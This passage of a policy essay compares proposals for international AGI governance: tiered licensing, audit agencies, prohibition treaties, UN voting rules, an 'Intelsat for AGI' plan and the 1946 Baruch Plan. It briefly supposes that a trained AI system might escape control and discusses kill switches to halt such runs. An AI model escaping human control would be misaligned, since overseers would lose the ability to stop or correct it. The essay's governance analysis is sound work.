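4. If it is unacceptable, nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control methods exist.

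"Tolerable" here means more dangerous than "manageable". A council of member states would set the boundaries between the tiers, a scientific commission would assess which tier a system belonged in, and an agency would write the licensing standards and check compliance.

States would probably spend the first years negotiating the protocol and setting up the licensing system. The laboratory's role would then depend on how the technology developed. If safety methods improved faster than capabilities, companies would keep nearly all their work and the laboratory would have little to do. If capabilities improved faster, companies would have to leave the most advanced systems to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would hold back from training the most powerful ones.

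This flexibility is the plan's main attraction, because governments can sign it without first agreeing on how dangerous AGI will be. But a laboratory cannot take over frontier development at short notice, so members would have to pay for chips and expert staff for years before knowing whether they needed them. The tiers also depend on measuring risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods are in their infancy. They point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year for each plant. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model, and a company might find out that a system belonged in the joint laboratory only after training it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reduce this danger by using the most cautious of the credible risk estimates.

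### An agency that supervises the companies

Scholefield and colleagues would leave development with the companies. The treaty they propose would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would have to undergo audits of their models, security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. The network could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

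This agency could start sooner than any of the laboratories, because the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025. It would spend its first years agreeing on common tests and getting access to models. The companies would keep their staff, weights and profits, but would have to let auditors in and stop work when told to.

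The auditors' tests are the weak point. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and a small change in a test's wording can alter the result. The treaty would therefore have to assign the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two approaches. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe.

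The most important choice in the treaty could be whether the agency must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe. If the agency had to prove danger, it would allow most models and might miss a threat that nobody had thought to test for. If developers had to prove safety, the agency would in effect be banning the most capable systems, because no one can yet prove that they are safe.

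The agency would also rely on national governments to enforce an order to pause. If a leading company's home state had not joined, or sided with the company, the agency could publish its findings but could not stop the training run.

### A treaty that prohibits superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who helped design MAGIC, has more recently argued for prohibition. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments to act before another warning shot. The treaty he drafted earlier with Wasil shows how a ban might work. Scholefield and colleagues report that its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the compute threshold, so that better algorithms did not make it useless.

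Members of a prohibition treaty would have to agree on what to ban. They could not wait to see whether a system was superintelligent, so they would have to ban something measurable, such as large training runs, and this would stop some harmless projects too. In its first years the treaty would need national laws, a register of large data centres and inspectors to check the register. Companies could still sell AI below the limit, but they would have to give up the more advanced systems that several of them were founded to build.

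Prohibition has one clear advantage over a laboratory, which is that nobody has to decide who controls a system that is never built. But the treaty would need inspection as intrusive as MAGIC's and would give its members no technology in return. Poorer countries in particular might see it as a way to deny them the benefits of AI. The treaty would also need a rule for ending the ban, or the members with the strongest AI industries would eventually leave. The fourth tier of the CIGI plan has such a rule, although somebody would still have to judge whether control methods had become adequate.

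Other campaigners want narrower bans. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on clear limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December, they had not done so.

### Does a "CERN for AI" distract from inspection?

Some people who want an inspection agency think the world lacks enforcement rather than research, and that talk of a "CERN for AI" makes it harder to create one. They think governments are most likely to fund a new public laboratory that trails the companies by a generation or more. It would add a competitor without slowing anyone down, and ministers could present it as a safety policy. Merging the leading companies would do more for safety, they argue, but would be much harder than creating a regulator.

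Chatham House warns that a centre without the best AI models would struggle to attract researchers and might move safety experts further from the systems they need to watch. It also suggests that the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization may be a better template.

Supporters of a joint project reply that inspection does not stop companies from racing. Under an inspection agency, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher may still work for rival companies, each with a reason to hurry. Brundage wants to remove that pressure by putting these experts on the same project. States would also have more to gain from joining a shared centre than from joining an agency, which mainly imposes obligations on them. And inspectors need tests that work, which a publicly funded centre could help develop.

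The critics are right that inspection should come first, because MAGIC, the CIGI plan and a prohibition treaty all depend on it, and Brundage's project would eventually need it too. An inspection agency would be useful whichever of these governments chose later, and even if they chose none, while a catch-up laboratory would be useful only if it caught up. But this is not an argument against a centre that does safety research without building frontier models, because inspectors could use its results from the start. If there were money for only one of these bodies, it should go to the inspection agency.

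### What governments and official panels have asked for

Governments have so far asked for supervision. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at UN headquarters. The appeal contains three demands.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
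2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

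The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Some reports counted 22 countries because there were 22 signatures, but two were Finnish and one was von der Leyen's. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Other leaders can still endorse the text.

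None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed the Call at its launch, so both leading AI countries were missing. The Call is not binding, founds no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out. Secretary-General Guterres welcomed it and repeated the Call's request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

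Støre and Stubb, the two leaders who launched the Call, treat UN control as negotiable. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would personally prefer a body of that kind within the UN, but he wanted to keep the options open so that people would not reject it merely for being part of the UN, as the Romanian site DCNews reported. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because he thought their approach more focused than the UN's.

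The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The delay is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but relying on existing EU and US laws would leave other countries dependent on American and European prosecutors.

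France, which had not signed in September, led a separate declaration, published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The governments that signed include Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed. The signatories agreed to work towards a common way of managing risk, a public collection of risk assessments and early warnings of serious incidents. The declaration is voluntary, and the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such promises have failed before when no regulator followed them up.

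The most detailed request to the UN about AGI itself came from a panel of experts in May 2025. The panel was convened by the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of all the Assembly's former presidents (dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*). Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired the panel, and its members included Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue.

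The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists what the panel wanted from the UN: a dedicated General Assembly session on AGI, a global observatory, a system for certifying safe AGI, and consideration of a UN convention and an international agency. The agency would help ensure that development was safe and that countries shared the benefits fairly. The panel, which warned that AGI could arrive within the decade, submitted its report to the Assembly's president, but its recommendations have no legal force.

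Neither the panel nor the governments that signed the September Call asked the UN to build AGI. A certification system or a test before deployment would apply to AGI that somebody else builds. A government that proposed a UN laboratory would therefore have to persuade the panel and the signatories, as well as the United States and China.

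## Deciding who votes and under what law

Any new AI body needs a founding legal document, which largely determines who can outvote whom. Governments could found the body inside the UN, by a General Assembly resolution or a Security Council decision, or they could write a new treaty and link the resulting body to the UN afterwards.

### A resolution, a Council decision or a treaty

The General Assembly is the easiest place to start. It could found a laboratory as a subsidiary organ under Article 7 of the United Nations Charter, and no state could veto the decision. Under Article 18, only members present and voting count, and abstainers do not count as voting, so fewer than half the members could be enough to pass it.

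A state could still refuse to pay. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay its share of the cost of peacekeeping in Egypt and the Congo. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that these costs were UN expenses, which Article 17 obliges members to bear, but the Soviet Union still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member two years in arrears loses its Assembly vote. The Assembly avoided enforcing this rule against a superpower by holding hardly any votes in its 1964 session.

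An Assembly laboratory would also have no authority over other developers, because Articles 10 to 14 give the Assembly itself no power to command states. The laboratory could bind a company only by contract.

A Security Council decision can bind states against their will, but any permanent member can veto it under Article 27. In practice, abstaining does not count as a veto. The Council has interpreted its powers broadly before, creating a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 although the Charter does not mention such courts. An AGI laboratory would be harder to justify than an inspectorate or a ban, because the Council would have to explain how building AGI removes a threat to peace. The Council would probably also need the General Assembly's help with funding, since the Assembly controls the UN budget.

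The Council reaches companies through their governments. Its resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to license large training runs, and Article 103 would give that duty priority over any other treaty. But a permanent member that ignored the resolution would be hard to punish, because under Articles 5 and 6 the Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the Council's recommendation, which that member could veto.

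A treaty binds only the states that join it. Under Article 59 of the UN Charter, the UN can start negotiations to create a new specialised agency. Article 63 lets the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 states, negotiate the agreement that links the agency to the UN, and the General Assembly must approve that agreement. Specialised agencies deal with economic, social and similar matters, so a body concerned mainly with security would fit better as a related organisation, like the IAEA.

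A treaty's rules for taking effect determine who can block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states that must all ratify it. It has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. The 1964 agreement on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, required the approval of only two governments to take effect (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966).

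Intelsat's founders also involved companies directly. Each government signed the main agreement, then either signed a second one on operations or named a telecommunications body, public or private, to sign it. The United States named a private company, COMSAT. Under an AGI treaty, OpenAI or Alibaba could sign a similar second agreement that obliges them to accept inspections and stop orders.

The United States could join without the two-thirds Senate vote that its constitution requires for a formal treaty. It joined Intelsat through an executive agreement that Congress had authorised, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Congress can authorise such an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses.

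### One vote per state, and how few people it takes

Members have equal votes in the Assembly and in many other international organisations. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, cites data on 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War. Roughly 45 per cent used majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent gave members unequal votes. The survey draws on work by the lawyers Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who argue that requiring a larger majority leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted and exploited, but makes decisions slower.

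Giving each state one vote gives people in small states far more voting weight than people in large ones. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The table ranks the UN's 193 members by population and adds them up from the smallest to find the fewest people whose states could form a majority. It uses the UN Population Division's estimates for mid-2025, published in 2024, and assumes that every member votes.

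| What the coalition could do | Least populous states needed | Their people (millions) | Share of world population (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a resolution by simple majority | 97 | 283 | 3.4 |
| Pass a resolution by two-thirds | 129 | 720 | 8.7 |
| Block a resolution that needs two-thirds | 65 | 78 | 0.9 |

These exact coalitions will never form, because the 97 smallest states include Norway, Singapore and Israel but also Belarus, Eritrea and Libya. Votes are still out of proportion to population, since China and India have 35 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of the Assembly's votes. A supporter of Assembly control therefore has to defend the equality of states, which protects small countries from large ones, and cannot claim that the Assembly represents people in proportion to their numbers.

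### The veto

If the Security Council ran an AGI project, its five permanent members, the main victors of the Second World War, would have a veto over it. They include the United States and China, but also Russia, which has no leading AI company. India, Japan and the Netherlands would have no veto, though Japanese and Dutch firms make equipment that advanced chip factories need.

Article 108 of the UN Charter makes the veto almost impossible to change, because any amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones. A new treaty could omit the veto, but the great powers would have to agree to that too. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether the veto should apply to punishments for breaking atomic rules.

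### Votes in proportion to something

Weighted voting gives larger members more votes, and most of the argument is over how to measure size. If an AGI project weighted votes by population, China and India would together have over a third of them. If it used computing power instead, the United States would have about three-quarters, by the UN scientific panel's figures, and could pass anything alone.

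Most existing bodies allocate votes by money. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes mainly follow the size of a member's economy. Changes to its founding treaty need 85 per cent of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block them alone. Forethought notes that at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, the EU has about 45 per cent of the votes and the other members about 10 per cent each. ITER is an encouraging precedent because the United States, China, Russia and India all accepted smaller shares than the EU, though many of its decisions need unanimity, so they have little reason to fear being outvoted.

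Developing countries have often resisted weighted voting, and they campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s. They have good reason to object if votes depend on money, because the poorest countries would have the least say over a technology that affects them as much as anyone.

### How Intelsat's largest member lost its majority

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone or left it to the telephone company AT&T. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US government chose to work with other countries instead. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and a network that also served poor countries would be better propaganda if other governments took part. AT&T would probably have concentrated on the profitable routes to Europe.

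Congress passed a satellite law in August 1962. Within a month the American government had decided to negotiate outside the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote per state. It negotiated with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they reached an interim agreement in August 1964.

Each member's share of the votes equalled its share of the costs. The United States started with 61 per cent, the United Kingdom with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. If the members could not agree unanimously, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the American representative could decide those alone.

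On 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States, the largest member, also needed some European support, and the Europeans could block a decision by voting together. But if a decision on the first satellites, their budget, contracts or launches had not been made after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points, and the United States could win with only Canada, Australia and Japan.

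As new members joined, existing members' quotas shrank proportionally. But the agreement capped the newcomers' combined share at 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below 83 per cent of its initial 61 per cent, or about 50.6 per cent.

The partners accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement, and all sides expected its technical lead to shrink by then. The permanent agreement dates from 1971 and took effect in February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). Votes on its Board of Governors depended on how much each member used the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total.

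A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second, so it no longer had a veto of its own. The agreement also created an Assembly of Parties with one vote per state. The Assembly could amend the treaty but could only give the board its views on general policy.

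GAO reported that the American investment share had fallen to 19 per cent by 1996, although it was still the largest among 139 members. By then private satellite companies and undersea fibre-optic cables were taking Intelsat's business. Some of Intelsat's own members thought intergovernmental decisions were too slow for a competitive market, according to *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), GAO testimony to Congress. Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company on 18 July 2001, and four private investors completed their purchase of that company in January 2005.

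Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology, and even give up its majority later. But sharing control of satellites was easier than sharing control of AGI would be. A member that lost a vote on satellites risked some money and prestige, and the United States expected its lead to shrink regardless of the agreement. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. A promise to renegotiate in ten years also gives the other members little protection if one member can ignore them by then.

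### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

In January 2026 Forethought adapted the 1964 bargain to AGI. The plan's nine founders would be the United States, the four English-speaking countries that share intelligence with it, and four countries the chip industry depends on. They would divide ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share of equity (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
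| All countries in good standing | 10 |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23 |

A country is in good standing if it does not train frontier models without permission and does not attack members. Votes would be based on equity, but companies and individuals would get no votes, unlike the shareholders in Bostrom's model.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives the reasoning. Other countries could obtain most of the benefits of a joint project by having a say in only a few decisions, while the United States ran it from day to day. These major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes:

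- which company builds the AGI
- limits on the values and loyalties that developers give it
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to hand the technology to private companies
- whom to exclude, and which countries are in good standing
- enforcement of the rules and changes to the treaty

The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States at all if only shares with votes count towards the total. Before anyone else had bought in, the United States would have 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. If the countries in good standing voted their 10 points too, it would still have more than two-thirds, with 52 of 77. It would need a partner only once other governments had bought more than one of the 23 points for sale, and never if companies bought all 23.

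Forethought's summary of the plan closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. Its draft treaty omits this requirement. Anyone who adapts the plan should restore the requirement, because without it the partners could pay for the project but have no power over it.

Forethought thinks the United States might join because its partners would share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee its supply of chips. Some Americans might also welcome a check on their own government. The partners could also press the United States to join by withholding chip-making machines, closing their markets to American AI or starting a rival project. Without a joint project, the United States might build an AGI over which they had no control.

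Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close. It considers the project most likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but thinks they probably won't. Without that expectation, the offer's main appeal would be sharing costs. That is a weak reason for the United States to accept foreign votes on how its companies deploy their models, since those companies already raise huge sums.

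The partners' shares are small too, since eight countries would split 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could reasonably insist on a larger share. Like the first Intelsat agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

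### Who could stop a risky training run?

Suppose the project's engineers want to start a training run, and its safety staff think the resulting system might escape control. Who can stop the run depends on the voting rule and on whether the run needs approval first or can go ahead unless the members vote to halt it. The table again assumes that everyone votes. For Forethought's plan, it also includes the condition that six founders must agree to a major decision.

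| Voting rule | Who can refuse approval | Who can halt a run that needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, simple majority | 97 states | 97 states |
| General Assembly, two-thirds | 65 states | 129 states |
| Security Council | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Nine members, if no permanent member objects |
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decision | The United States | The United States |
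| Intelsat for AGI, major decision | The United States, any four founders, or countries with over a third of the votes | The United States and five other founders, if two-thirds of the votes are in favour |

If a run needs the Council's approval, France alone can veto it, but if a run can proceed until the Council objects, France alone can veto the objection and keep the run going. The drafters should settle what happens when members cannot agree before they negotiate percentages. If they fear a reckless run more than a delayed one, they should require approval for every large run. A member with a secret programme of its own could then refuse approval in order to catch up, a danger that Brundage also sees in a joint project.

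Under Forethought's plan, starting a training run is not a major decision, so the United States would decide. The other members would have to rely on the project's responsible scaling policy, which would set out the safety measures needed before each increase in capability. Adopting that policy would take two-thirds of the votes, but members would have to write it before they knew which runs would worry them. Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. If one switch could shut down a data centre, a founding member such as Canada could stop a run after losing the vote on it.

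None of these votes would stop a training run outside the project unless the developer's government obeyed the result. Under Forethought's plan, members would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and non-members would have to observe the same limit to stay in good standing. A country that refused both arrangements would have made no such promise and would be excluded from AI-related trade as a penalty.

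### Equal voice and the consent of the powerful

In the General Assembly, the United States and China together have two of the 193 votes. The other members could outvote them and still have no AGI project, because the two countries could refuse to take part and keep their companies, chips and engineers at home. Even if they joined a treaty that gave them no veto, they would have one in practice if they could withdraw on three months' notice, as Intelsat's members could.

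A designer could copy Forethought's proposal, but most governments would then have almost no say and little reason to regard the project as legitimate. Giving every government an equal vote on everything would be fairer to those governments, but the leading AI countries would probably not join.

The better compromise is to require two majorities for a short list of serious decisions. Many decisions of the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote, already need the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An AGI project could require any training run above a set size to be approved by a majority of all member states and by two-thirds of votes weighted by contribution. A large contributor could then block a dangerous run, and so could a majority of small states, but neither could approve one alone.

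This would give poor countries a practical power to refuse. It would be too slow for emergencies such as a cyberattack on the laboratory, so the director would need authority to act alone and report afterwards. The United States might still object that countries that pay nothing could hold up a project on its soil. Its partners could offer to shorten the list of grave decisions, but the list would have to include the largest training runs.

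## Past attempts to let an international authority own a technology

With Intelsat, the United States shared control of a satellite network but kept the largest vote. A UN-controlled AGI project would require governments to give up more control, because an international body would own and run the technology. Governments have negotiated over such a body at least twice. In 1946 they discussed an authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic plants, but they never set it up. In 1982 they adopted a treaty that provided for an international company to mine the deep seabed, and by 2025 the company had still not begun mining.

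### Why inspection alone looked hopeless in 1946

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons while spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to develop the position of the United States, the only country with the bomb. David Lilienthal, who had run a federal electricity agency, led its board of consultants. The board's report was mainly the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026).

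In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March 1946, the consultants unanimously rejected the solution most people had in mind, banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Their main reason was that most of the steps in peaceful and military atomic work are nearly identical. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, so an inspector who found one would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the plutonium.

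The consultants also doubted that inspectors could keep up with the science. Inspectors cannot look for a process they have never heard of, and an operator planning to cheat would hide the discovery that made cheating possible. The inspectors would therefore have to know as much as the people they inspected, but the consultants thought few good scientists would want a career of auditing and policing.

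One plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to keep track of individual scientists and perhaps students, and they would see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start secret work of its own.

This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants an oversight agency for AI but no international laboratory. The same large training run can produce a model that designs medicines and one that designs weapons, and inspectors who fell behind the companies' research would not know what to test for. But the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection. The IAEA, the weaker successor that governments founded in 1957, has inspected national plants for decades without owning them.

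### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants wanted to take the dangerous work away from individual countries. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own and operate every uranium and thorium mine, every refinery and every plant that made material for bombs. It would also research both peaceful and military uses. Countries could still run power stations and research reactors under licence, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons.

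Ownership would make inspection much easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the law, whatever they said the uranium was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls this a "red light". Inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, and other countries would have time to react before anyone had a bomb. The ban on large training runs outside MAGIC's laboratory would work the same way.

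The Authority's own laboratories would keep its staff at the front of the field and give good scientists a reason to join. The consultants pointed out that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous, but that physics did not require them to be. Someone might discover how to build small ones, and the people responsible for preventing atomic war needed to discover it first.

A host country might still seize the plants on its territory. The consultants therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a seizure would warn the other countries and leave them with plants of their own. This would work less well for AGI, because a government that seized one data centre might obtain the complete model weights and copy them, unless the system was designed so that no single site held a usable set.

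*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the United States hand over its atomic advantage in stages. It would first share some theory, so that the other members of the UN commission could understand the problem. The Authority would then take control of raw materials, and later of plants and bombs. The report left the exact order to negotiation, on the grounds that it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. It also reassured American readers that the main plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition. If the plan collapsed halfway, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which Soviet readers could also conclude.

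### What Baruch changed and what the Soviet Union demanded

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, as Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, and he made three important changes.

Baruch left much of the mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's supervision. He also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

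Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. He wanted a treaty to ban the bomb immediately, with enforcement to be discussed afterward. The three proposals differed most on who would own the plants and who had to act first.

| Question | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mines uranium? | The Authority | Largely private industry, under the Authority's control | Not covered |
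| Who makes bomb material? | The Authority | The Authority | Nobody, for weapons; otherwise not covered |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | Late in a staged handover, on a negotiated timetable | When the control system and punishments are in force | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators? | Other countries, alone or together | The UN, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, with a veto over UN action |

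The veto became the most public dispute, although it probably mattered least. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real punishment would be war, which other countries could wage without the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch left himself little room to compromise by telling Americans how important the issue was. The dispute also gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse that was unrelated to how atomic plants should be run.

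### The vote and the end of the talks

In July 1946 Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. The commission turned to its scientific committee, which reported in October that it saw no technical reason why control should be impossible. The Soviet member called the committee's conclusions hypothetical because the scientists had agreed to ignore politics and most of their information came from the United States.

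The Soviet position then moved a little. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his government that it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's files. But the inspectors would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In later talks the Soviet Union accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and offered almost nothing on secret ones.

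At the end of December 1946, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the commission.

The commission's second report, in September 1947, described the Authority's powers in much more detail. The Authority would hold its plants in trust for the member states, and the treaty would set their distribution, because that decision was too important militarily to leave to the Authority's staff. The report also contained 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, including when an inspector would need a warrant. This time the Soviet Union voted against the report.

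In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly suspended the commission's talks.

### Why the atomic plan failed

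One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that Stalin would never have agreed to it. He had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building the bomb.

The Americans were not very committed either. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because only America had the bomb. Oppenheimer later called Baruch's plan a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were using the talks mainly for propaganda.

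Even sincere negotiators would have struggled to agree on which side should make the first concession. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and the progress of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's timetable was just as one-sided, since it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

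Secrecy made this worse in two ways. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown their air force where to find the Soviet plants, and might have weakened Stalin's grip on his country. The Americans also knew so little about Soviet progress that their estimates of when it would produce a bomb ranged from five years to 25. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, usually said 20. He believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's high-grade uranium, but he kept that effort secret, so few people could question his forecast. Americans who expected the monopoly to last 20 years had little reason to bargain it away.

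The wider quarrel between the two countries made all of these problems harder to solve. They disagreed over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey, and early in 1946 Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring that had been collecting atomic secrets.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, more equal military power or much less conflict over Europe and Asia. They are careful not to infer too much from one case, especially one in which historians know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

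The Soviet Union might have refused almost any plan in 1946, so the failure does not prove that an international body could never own a dangerous technology. It also does not suggest that a cleverer treaty would have worked. A better test of a design is whether it would have removed each side's particular reasons for refusing.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in how far the plan got. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only atomic power had officially proposed giving its bombs and factories to an international authority. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb and the war, and to scientists who organised effectively. Support from officials who cared mainly about national power also helped, but it disappeared quickly once relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

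### Which of these causes would recur with AGI

The dispute over who goes first would recur. If the United States and China agreed to merge their AGI work, each would have to reveal its best methods before it could be sure that the other had revealed everything. Inspections would again be reassuring but dangerous, because an inspector who could check a data centre thoroughly might also learn how to attack it or steal from it.

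Governments could again overestimate their lead, because they have to guess how far behind their rivals are. Officials who think they have a long lead will see less need for a treaty. Leaders who expect a rival to reach AGI first might also be urged to use or threaten force. In the late 1940s, several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war.

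Other causes were specific to 1946. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union and the United States were dividing a ruined Europe, and only the United States had atomic weapons. The United States and China are closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons, which might make an equal exchange easier to design.

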